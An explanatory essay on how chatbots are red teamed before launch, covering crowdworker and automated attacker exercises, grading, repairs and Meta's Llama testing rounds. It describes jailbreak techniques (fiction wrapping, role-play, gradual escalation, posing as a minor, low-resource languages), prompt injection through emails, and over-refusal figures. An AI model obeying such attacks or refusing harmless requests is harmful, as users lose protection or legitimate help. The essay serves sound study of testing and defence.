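# Red teaming chatbots before launch and what the results show

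## What it means to red team a chatbot

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer learns how it fails. A company that does this to its own chatbot before launch may find that the chatbot gives forbidden answers in most cases. If the figure becomes public, the company may reply that its testers were trying to make the chatbot fail. A dispute of this kind arose over Meta, the owner of Facebook, in February 2026, when Axios published *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Both sides in such a dispute may be describing the same exercise accurately. Understanding how requires knowing what the testers were testing and what they counted as a failure.

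### The product and its rules

A chatbot is software that holds a conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and then trained further to answer helpfully and decline some requests. The model is only one part of what a customer uses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with input from over 100 experts, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. Its example of a system is a chatbot, which combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface.

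A message to a chatbot typically passes through several stages. A filter may check the message first and block it. If it gets through, the software adds it to the developer's standing instructions, the "system prompt", which users usually do not see and which may set the chatbot's tone, persona and limits. The model then generates a response, which another filter may check before the user sees it. Generation usually involves some randomness, so the chatbot can refuse a message once and fully answer the same message the next time.

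"The chatbot failed" can therefore describe different events. Someone who tests the bare model learns what the model will produce, which is not always what a customer would see. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft's AI red team warn that an attack that works on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that a tester who ignores the filters and databases around the model will probably miss weaknesses that a real attacker would use.

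A content policy is the developer's written rules on what the chatbot may and may not say, and a violating response is an answer that breaks those rules. An answer can appal the public without being a violating response, because the rules themselves may be bad. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages when Reuters reviewed it in 2025, allowed chatbots to engage children in "sensual" chat until Meta backtracked, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025).

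The comparison can also be hard, even on a mild subject. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked ten prompts that earlier researchers had used to test models for forbidden political activity against OpenAI's usage policy. The policy prohibited political campaigning, including campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". One prompt asked whether the model could provide persuasive scripts for phoning constituents during a campaign. Meta's Llama 3 produced a bland template in which the candidate gives a name and an office and asks what is on the voter's mind.

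Whether that is a violation is debatable. It is campaign material of a sort, but it targets no particular group and is barely persuasive, and a question that begins "Can you" may only be asking what the model is able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues classed this prompt and six others as borderline. They thought that complying would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten prompts, and that it clearly would not for two. A person or a model still has to grade each answer as a pass or a fail. If a model complied with all ten requests, a grader who passed every borderline answer would count one violation, while a grader who failed them all would count eight.

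### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. In both cases, people played the enemy to find weaknesses in their own side's plans. One reason to assign this job formally is social. In *Red Team*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the author Micah Zenko described command staffs who work side by side for up to 20 hours a day and find it very difficult to challenge the thinking of everyone around them.

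Computer security took up the method in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to play attackers against classified systems. A security red team usually has a specific objective, such as obtaining one confidential dataset. It does not try to catalogue every weakness, according to *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of professional red teamers, and it tests the defenders' reactions as well as their technology. These exercises are typically one-off and depend heavily on the team's skill, which is why they do not support statistical inference, according to *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021). The client gets an account of how the attackers got in.

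Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for security flaws. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the team focused increasingly on what chatbots say. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes this newer kind of red teaming as deliberately provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses before users do so, intentionally or by accident. The paper compares this work to content moderation on social media. A risk management expert interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) makes the same comparison and describes the job as "testing in advance to avoid AI output harmful content". At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, including some children, tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content. That October, President Biden signed an executive order, since rescinded, that defined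 AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

The purpose of red teaming changed with these moves, though the name stayed the same. AI red teamers generally want to cover a system's whole "harm surface", as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls it, which is close to the opposite of what a security red team wants. They also increasingly report numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that an exercise that used to yield qualitative findings about weaknesses now often yields an attack success rate, which people use to compare systems.

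Researchers complain that the term "red teaming" no longer has an agreed meaning. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises, five at AI companies and one at DEF CON, and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on what red teaming is for, what testers should test, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. They wondered whether regulators could write requirements around it, or whether it was "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming should question a plan from the start, including whether the product needs AI at all, and that AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming and should borrow more of its methods. Readers of test results therefore learn very little from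 the bare statement that a chatbot was red teamed.

At least for chatbots, though, red teaming has a usable core definition. Somebody deliberately tries to make the chatbot break its content policy so that the developer can learn how it breaks. Testers can pose as malicious users, but Microsoft's team also poses as ordinary ones, such as a person in distress who mentions self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when a chatbot produces harmful content for a user like this than for someone who tricked it. These tests are still deliberate attempts to find failures, because the testers choose situations that they suspect the chatbot will handle badly.

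### Benchmarks, audits and monitoring

People often confuse red teaming with other kinds of checking, which causes some of the disagreement about published results. In a 2024 review of commercial developers' practices, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) treated benchmark tests, red teaming and monitoring after release as separate. It did not evaluate how well any of them work.

A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed set of questions or tasks, so that models can be compared. Its designers often intend the tasks to represent real use. A red team has no fixed set, so if a chatbot refuses a request, the tester can rephrase it, change the subject and come back, or try a different weakness. Bengio and colleagues regard this ability to adapt to the system as a key advantage of red teaming, and mention research that questions whether the results are reproducible.

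Benchmarks also cover only the harms that somebody has already thought of. Microsoft's red team tested how someone could use a state-of-the-art language model to automate scams. The testers wrote a prompt that told the model nobody would be harmed and described persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, which gave them an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Existing test questions would have been of little use here, although a finding like this can lead somebody to write new ones. Separate teams at Microsoft run the standard safety benchmarks.

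An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system complies with a standard, policy or procedure. Auditors need to know in advance what compliance looks like. Their review can end in a pass, but red teaming can't, because a team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access. Bengio and colleagues caution that an absence of findings does not show that the risks are low. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This seems right, because staff who expect a grade have a reason to keep quiet about the weak spots a red team needs to hear about. An auditor could sensibly check whether a developer carried out red teaming and acted on the findings, but that would be a review of the developer's procedures.

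Monitoring takes place after release. The developer checks how people use the product for violations of its policies, and may restrict the accounts of users who commit them. Most people using the product are presumably not trying to break it, so monitoring can show how often things go wrong in ordinary use, provided that the developer examines a fair sample of conversations and recognises violations when it sees them. However, a user has to run into a fault before the developer can observe it. Red teaming before launch is supposed to find faults before users do, but the testers' conversations are unlike most users' conversations.

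### Two borderline cases

A developer can keep a list of prompts that once drew violating responses and use a program to send the whole list to each new version of the chatbot and count the failures. Feffer and colleagues mention one such list, a public dataset of 38,961 attacks from an exercise at the AI company Anthropic, released to help others test their models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) discusses such fixed prompt collections as part of red teaming, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that automation has blurred the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking.

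The rerun is better described as a benchmark. The people who first wrote the prompts were red teaming, because they were searching for weaknesses in the system in front of them. The program is not searching, since it sends the same next message whatever the chatbot answers. The distinction also matters in practice. If the developer has since trained the chatbot on those prompts, a good score may show only that the old weaknesses have been fixed. An automated test can still be red teaming if the program reads each refusal and writes a new attempt in response, as a human red teamer does. The rerun is an unusual benchmark, however, because its prompts come from people who were trying to cause failures, so it does not represent ordinary use.

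The other case is a journalist who opens an account on a released chatbot, tries to get forbidden answers out of it and publishes the results. The method is the same as a red team's. Bengio and colleagues allow for red teaming by outsiders, who have less access than staff but may notice different things, and Gillespie and colleagues include hackers, volunteers and everyday users among the people who do it. Although the chatbot has already been released, this isn't monitoring, because the journalist writes the messages rather than observing other people's. The purpose is less clearly that of red teaming, since a journalist works for readers and the developer may not learn of the faults until the day of publication. If the developer then uses the published conversations to fix the chatbot, the exercise has served the purpose of red teaming, whatever the journalist intended.

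It makes sense, then, to count the journalist's probing as red teaming from outside, though it tests the product on sale, including its filters. A developer cannot dismiss the results by saying that no customer ever had access to that version. The developer can still object that the journalist chose the messages to provoke, so the results do not show how often an ordinary customer would get such an answer.

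## How testers draw out violating responses

A red-team exercise usually has six steps. The developer chooses which areas of its content policy to test, decides what kind of attacker to imagine, and finds people or programs to play that attacker. The testers then talk with the chatbot, somebody grades its answers, and the team records what it found. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published an unusually full account of an early exercise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how paid workers made the 38,961 attacks in the public dataset mentioned earlier.

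### One exercise, step by step

Anthropic's team let the workers choose almost any subject. It told them to get an AI assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave them a short list of example topics. Reviewers later labelled a sample of the conversations using a list of 20 topics. Discrimination, hate speech and violence came up often, and child abuse, self-harm and terrorism less so. The reviewers also used the label "Other" a lot, so the workers were evidently trying things outside the list. But nobody in the dataset asked for a malicious program, even though the models had learned partly from computer code. Anthropic's more recent tests go area by area. A June 2026 system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) from Anthropic had separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity.

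The next step is the threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what counts as success. In the 2022 exercise, the attacker was in effect a member of the public with a chat window and a few minutes to spare, who wanted the assistant to misbehave and knew nothing about how it worked. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers judge whether they had succeeded. Strictly speaking, the exercise did not count violating responses, because the workers had no content policy to compare the answers with.

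Developers now write more specific threat models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate ones for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The right threat model also depends on who can use the product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Fable's testers should imagine a stranger trying to get past those safeguards. For Mythos, the more worrying attacker is probably someone inside an approved organisation, or someone who has stolen its login.

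For testers, Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers there earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. They talked to one of 12 models at random, without knowing which. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with four versions of each size:

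- a plain language model;
- a model that had example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant to imitate;
- a model that wrote 16 answers each time and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
- a model that had gone through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to earn high marks from the scoring model.

Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. After every message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Since a model's answers vary at random, this gave the worker two chances to get a harmful answer. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges.

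Testers use a fairly small set of approaches. They can ask directly for something forbidden, invent a pretext that makes the request look legitimate, or ask the model to play a character who would not follow the chatbot's rules. They can also start with something harmless and escalate gradually, so that no single message seems like a big change. An adult tester can pose as a teenager to see whether the chatbot applies stricter rules to minors.

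How a tester poses as a teenager affects what the test measures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model behind ChatGPT follows stricter rules when the system knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A tester who only drops hints about school is testing whether the system makes that prediction. If the account already lists a minor's age, the test shows how the model responds when the system knows the user is a minor. OpenAI ran its under-18 tests with the protections for minors in place, so the results are probably of little use for estimating how many teenagers the system mistakes for adults.

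Grading was the weakest part of Anthropic's exercise. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and on average they reported success about 35% of the time. To check these ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa for the reviewers and the original worker together was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. They call this "poor to fair agreement". A written policy would probably have helped, though it would not have settled every borderline case.

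The choice of grader also affected the main result. The scoring model had learned from the workers' choices between pairs of answers. The versions with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger according to its scores, while the other versions did not. Size made no clear difference to any version in the workers' own ratings. The scoring model was hardly an independent grader, since Anthropic had trained the reinforcement learning versions to do well on its scores. Both graders favoured the version that kept the best of 16 answers, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often avoided harm by being evasive.

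Anthropic's earlier research had suggested that giving a model examples of good conversations made it noticeably safer, but the workers found such models no harder to attack than plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prompts in the earlier research were less adversarial than those of a live tester trying to get a bad answer.

For every attack, the team kept the worker's plan, the full conversation and the ratings. The researchers could then group similar attacks, including 916 attempts to obtain personal information. When they read the assistant's replies, they found that some of the addresses it had supplied were made up, which a count of failures alone would not have shown. Developers also need the full conversation to reproduce a fault and train against it.

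### Staff, contractors, experts and the public

Paid crowds produce many attempts, but of uneven quality. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers made some 80% of the attacks. Their pay depended on how many tasks they finished, and some reused a template for requesting insults, changing only the target and the first letter. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that the assistant would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character. The released dataset did not contain this type of attack.

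Staff know the system and can spend longer testing it, but their knowledge can also limit what they look for. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming, recruited in China. One said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults that the training suggests, and become less creative. Another recalled a manager who discouraged attacks already documented online, because the engineers "would have fixed it already". That seems a poor reason to skip those attacks, since trying them would show whether the engineers had fixed the problem.

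Staff may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is only in English. Such a team could easily miss a slur in another language or wrong advice about a foreign law.

On some subjects, only an expert can grade the answer. Anthropic's workers asked for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers. How alarming an answer looks doesn't establish whether its instructions would work. Experts may also look for different harms. The specialists who tested the image generator DALL·E 2 raised copyright and trademark problems, which Ganguli and colleagues did not find or consider.

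However, subject experts do not always know how a chatbot's users will react. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on a therapy chatbot with help from psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but they often left users confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot delivered them, and the team had to shorten them. The psychologists, who could have spotted bad clinical advice, did not foresee this reaction.

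Public exercises bring in people whom a developer would not think to hire. Majumdar and colleagues describe the 2023 event at DEF CON as the largest AI red teaming exercise ever. A crowd of that size probably finds odd phrasings and personal concerns that a small team would miss. It is less suited to attacks that take days of work, or to subjects where a successful answer would be dangerous to share. Some developers keep a smaller public test running through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work. Anthropic's June card covers a bounty for hidden instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. Bounty hunters have a strong reason to persist, but little reason to report where the model resisted their attacks.

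### Models that write the prompts

Human testers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues used language models instead in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind. One model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model estimated the probability that each answer was offensive.

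The attacker was also Gopher. In the simplest version, the researchers gave it the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. Only about 2.3% of the questions themselves were classed as offensive, compared with 36% in an earlier dataset of questions from paid human adversaries.

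Perez and colleagues then made the attacker more aggressive. Before it wrote a new question, they showed it five of its earlier ones, strongly favoring questions that had worked. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(10*r*), where *r* is the grader's probability that the answer was offensive, so a question with *r* = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with *r* = 0. They also trained the attacker on its successful questions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that rose with *r*.

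With reinforcement learning, the attacker drew offensive answers from the same chatbot more than 40% of the time, according to the same grader. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because training had led it to mostly repeat one effective question, which was what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The training included a penalty for departing from the attacker's original way of writing. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of the human adversaries. A developer who wants to find many different faults may therefore learn more from an attacker that succeeds less often.

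Automation found problems people had missed. Perez and colleagues identified the 100 phrases most likely to make an answer offensive, and 37 of them did not appear in the human dataset. They could also look for other kinds of fault by changing the heading of the attacker's list. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 answers contained one. Some were for real helplines, including a suicide hotline, that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context.

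An attacker model can only learn to produce failures that its grader recognises. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed grader can miss whole types of failure, and recommend their method as a complement to manual testing. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) objects that developers often cannot say in advance what a failure looks like. Its researchers first explore what the model produces, then build a grader suited to that model and train the attacker against it, with an extra reward for variety. This should help with problems like the "invisible" questions, but somebody still has to look at the outputs and decide which ones are bad.

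OpenAI now uses attacker models routinely. To test GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, it assembled a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, written by attacker models including GPT-Red. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had learned more than how to refuse familiar attacks. However, OpenAI had told the attackers to break earlier GPT models, and a prompt that works on an old model may not work on the new one. A good score on this set is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a good score against an attacker that had practised on Astra.

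Not all red teamers trust automation. *Organization Matters* reports that 11 of 15 red teamers had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One did use ChatGPT to produce many versions of an existing piece of misinformation, after finding that convincing examples were scarce. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Microsoft's red team learned from testing 100 products that automation increases coverage but human oversight remains indispensable.

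### Attackers that adapt over many turns

Testers need several messages to escalate gradually. Perez and colleagues also let their attacker and the chatbot exchange up to 16 messages, eight each, and generated 4,000 conversations with each method. In all the adversarial versions, the share of the chatbot's answers that were offensive tended to rise as the conversation went on. Offensive answers made further offensive answers more likely, which a test that stops after one message would not detect.

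OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that read each answer and change their strategy over several turns. Because the attackers respond to Astra's own answers, this test is less open to the objection that its prompts were meant for older models. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and counted a defence as successful only if Astra gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI ran the test without the filters and other safeguards of the released product.

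Some of OpenAI's simulated users are closer to vulnerable people than to criminals. In its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a program plays the user through a long conversation, and OpenAI grades every answer instead of only the last one, as it does in its standard tests. Other conversations, about self-harm and violence, test whether the model can recognise danger that becomes clear only over several messages. OpenAI calls its simulated users realistic but adversarial, though outsiders can't easily judge how closely they resemble real people in distress. A model that handles the simulation well may still mishandle someone who writes differently.

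Anthropic reports on single requests and longer conversations separately, and the results can differ. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. In July, Anthropic had introduced multi-turn tests on election integrity for Claude Opus 5, and counted borderline answers as well as failures. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, improved how both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests.

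Google distinguishes several kinds of testing. In a progress report, Google (2025) separates security-focused red teaming, which simulates real attacks, from content-focused red teaming. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* mentions a Content Adversarial Red Team and specialised tests of safety for young users. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says its safety scores come from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming". Without that label, a table of safety scores would not show whether anyone had tried to break the model. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google also covers independent external testing and the model's resistance to adversarial attack in separate sections.

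### Obstacles inside the company

The interviewees in *Organization Matters* describe red teaming as less orderly than developers' published accounts make it look. Their accounts show how an exercise can go wrong before anyone has typed a prompt. They are a small group from one country, several are university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience, so their accounts cannot show how common these problems are at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

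Red teaming often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay. One tester said that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the red team should let the "blue team", the colleagues defending the system, win. Another said his team got into the system behind a weather prediction program and produced fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A short list of findings from such an exercise would reveal very little about the software.

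Managers can also make the task too narrow. A crisis management expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. This test is easy to grade, but it misses harmful answers that use none of the listed terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. Testers did not seem to share a threat model. When the researchers asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers ranged from people who believe things easily to teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's own platform.

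Red teamers often had little standing to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days with violent or pornographic material. One woman said her managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained about its effect on them. Anthropic's 2022 workers received warnings, could choose topics they felt able to handle, and mostly said they enjoyed the task. They could also stop after five conversations, which is harder for people employed as red teamers.

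## From a finding to a fix and a release decision

What a company does about a violating response depends partly on why it was testing. Early in development, testers mostly look for unknown faults, and a single odd conversation can be a valuable result. To repair a fault, developers usually need many examples of it. After the repair, they rerun the old attacks to check that the fault has not returned, which they call regression testing. Shortly before launch, managers want to know whether the product is good enough to release.

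These purposes require different testing methods. A team looking for unknown faults should drop an attack that keeps working and try something else, while a team collecting training material should repeat it in as many variations as it can. But one exercise often has to serve several purposes. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes recurring exercises whose findings went into both the safety benchmarks and the safety training data.

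Majumdar and colleagues say an organisation should record its red team's findings, rank them by risk, make repairs, and check that the repairs have not caused new problems. They don't think it has to fix everything the red team finds, but they call red teaming without this follow-up "merely a performative exercise".

### One finding and its possible repairs

In an invented example, a tester uses an account that lists the user's age as 15 and asks a chatbot how to live on very little food. The chatbot refuses and suggests talking to a parent or a doctor. The tester then asks for a short story in which a wrestling coach gives a boy a week's meal plan for losing weight fast. The chatbot writes the story and includes the full plan. The company's content policy forbids encouraging minors to diet dangerously, but it doesn't mention fiction.

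The company could start by clarifying the policy. One grader might fail the story because a reader could follow the plan, while another might pass it because the coach is plainly the villain. The policy staff might decide that a story for a minor can portray an eating disorder but can't contain usable instructions. This wouldn't change the chatbot's behaviour right away, but it would give the people who train and grade the chatbot the same idea of a good answer. Without that, it would be unclear what the other repairs should achieve.

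The company could then train the model on better answers. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on an earlier Llama model, describes several ways of doing this. In one, trained workers wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe response, then wrote the response the model should have given. After a few thousand of these examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the workers' own, so Meta switched to having workers write a prompt, compare several of the model's answers and choose the safest. Meta used these choices to train a scoring model, which it then used in reinforcement learning with the same adversarial prompts.

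Meta also used a method that needed less writing. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only when its scoring model gave it a higher score than the original.

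For the wrestling story, the training examples should include poems, film scripts and other sports. Otherwise the model may learn to be careful only with stories about wrestling coaches. Meta's guidelines told workers writing the better answers to deal with any immediate safety concern first, then explain the risks, and then give further information if possible. A good answer here might be a story about the boy and his coach that leaves out the quantities.

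A filter would be quicker than retraining the model. The company could have a separate program check every response to a minor's account and block any that contains a starvation diet. The filter might catch meal plans that users obtain through tricks the testers never tried, but it might also block a history essay about wartime rationing.

Restricting a feature or an age group is a blunter fix. The company could turn off story writing for users under 18, or close the chatbot to them entirely. Either would deprive many teenagers of something harmless, and would work only for users whose age the company knows or guesses correctly. OpenAI uses a narrower restriction, training GPT-6 Astra not to take part in romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18. In cybersecurity, it restricted access by customer, and at first planned to open Astra's most advanced abilities only to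 a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

If the story turns out to be one of dozens of similar faults, the company may have to delay the launch. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by the model. The last resort is to cancel the launch; Meta did not release the product whose test results Axios published.

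A company would probably combine several of these repairs, perhaps adding a filter within days and addressing the problem when it trains the next version of the model. The testers would then have to retry the original request, along with new variations and some harmless requests about food and sport.

### The cost of refusing too much

The harmless requests matter because a chatbot that refuses everything never breaks a policy on forbidden content. If the fix is too broad, the chatbot in the example might refuse to tell a young wrestler what to eat before a match or, worse, refuse to tell a worried teenager the signs of anorexia. Developers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal or false refusal.

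To measure the effect of safety training, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on different amounts of safety data, from none to all of its roughly 100,000 examples. Each version also trained on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour. With more safety data, safety scores rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed constant. However, people who used the versions trained on more safety data noticed that these models answered some questions more cautiously.

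Meta therefore built a program to detect refusals and counted how often the model turned down legitimate requests. The rate rose as Meta added safety data. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's ordinary helpfulness tests. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Words like "bomb" sometimes triggered these refusals. Because Meta picked these prompts to be difficult, the higher rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users were needlessly refused. The results still show that a model can stop answering certain harmless questions while its average helpfulness score stays the same.

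What counts as over-refusal also depends on the policy. In one example from the paper, the prompt asked for a "silly guide" to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. With a safety instruction in front of the request, the model refused and gave a short lecture about misinformation. Meta had classed the prompt as disinformation, so the refusal was correct under its policy, though many people would have thought the user was joking.

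OpenAI tracks both errors for Astra by plotting how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was less likely to add unnecessary or judgmental warnings. Plotting both is useful because a company can nearly always improve one score by making the other worse. But OpenAI tested the model without its surrounding safeguards, which can also block requests. Two days before the launch, OpenAI warned that its new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The chart therefore probably makes Astra look more permissive than the product customers received.

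### Meta's testing rounds

*Llama 2* is a useful historical example because it gives figures for several rounds of the same cycle. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and people from outside firms. Some specialised in election fraud, civil rights or creative writing. Each tester belonged to a subteam that focused on one type of risk or one method of attack. After every exercise, Meta analysed the conversations, used them in training, and sent the testers a new version of the model.

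Meta measured progress by the average number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a violating response. For its 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time a tester needed to find a violation rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

Unlike a percentage, a rate per hour reflects how much work an attack takes, but it also depends heavily on the testers. The rate could have fallen partly because they got bored or ran out of ideas, and the paper does not separate these effects from the repairs. The fall is large enough that the repairs probably caused most of it. At the final rate, a hundred testers would still find 45 violating prompts in an hour.

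Meta also ran the successful prompts from earlier exercises against each new version, which rejected 90% of them on average. This is decent evidence that the training worked, but about one in ten known attacks still succeeded, even though Meta had their exact wording and had trained on data from the exercises.

Meta could see from the testers' comments that the model had learned to recognise unsafe content before it learned to withhold it, which a count of violations would have missed. Early versions simply produced the content. Slightly later versions first said that it was inappropriate and then provided it anyway, with a phrase like "With that said, here's how". Meta says the latest versions no longer did this. Another tester found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably produced content that the model otherwise withheld, which is the trick in the wrestling example.

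A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported that the cycle had not stopped some attacks, which continued to work across successive versions of Llama 3, particularly in combination. One was to wrap a forbidden request in a hypothetical or fictional scenario, a method developers had known about for at least a year. Testers also obtained violating responses in languages for which the model had little safety training. The Llama 2 exercises had targeted only English output, although testers wrote some prompts in other languages. Llama 3 could also use outside tools, which made further kinds of attack possible.

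### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI uses attacker models for training as well as testing, because people cannot write enough attacks to cover every variation. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains how the company trained an attacker of that name at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a failure. The defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and also finished their assigned task, so they could not earn it by refusing every task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

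The training focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override an AI system's instructions, often by hiding new ones in an email or web page that the system reads. A successful injection can make an AI agent send private files to a stranger. Because this is different from a chatbot giving a forbidden answer, the results show whether this kind of repair can work, but they are only indirect evidence of whether it makes a chatbot follow its content policy.

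On a copy of a public test, using scenarios unlike those in its training, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. An early version of GPT-Red learned to write text that looked like the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked against GPT-5.1 up to 95% of the time or more, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red's attempts to directly override GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions succeeded only 0.05% of the time.

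The last figure is impressive, but it measures the model's performance against the same attacker used in its training. OpenAI acknowledges that as it continued this training, it found new threats that could break existing models. It also checked whether GPT-5.6's safety gains came merely from refusing more or losing ability, and found that they did not.

For Astra, OpenAI combined this training with other checks. It reran jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse) from earlier testing and attacked Astra with its newest automated red teamers. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

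The better evidence comes from the attackers that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI describes those in the longer conversations as "quite different" from the ones used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. OpenAI calls this promising evidence that the repair generalises, which seems fair. But OpenAI also chose and built these attackers, so they may reflect some of its assumptions about what an attack looks like.

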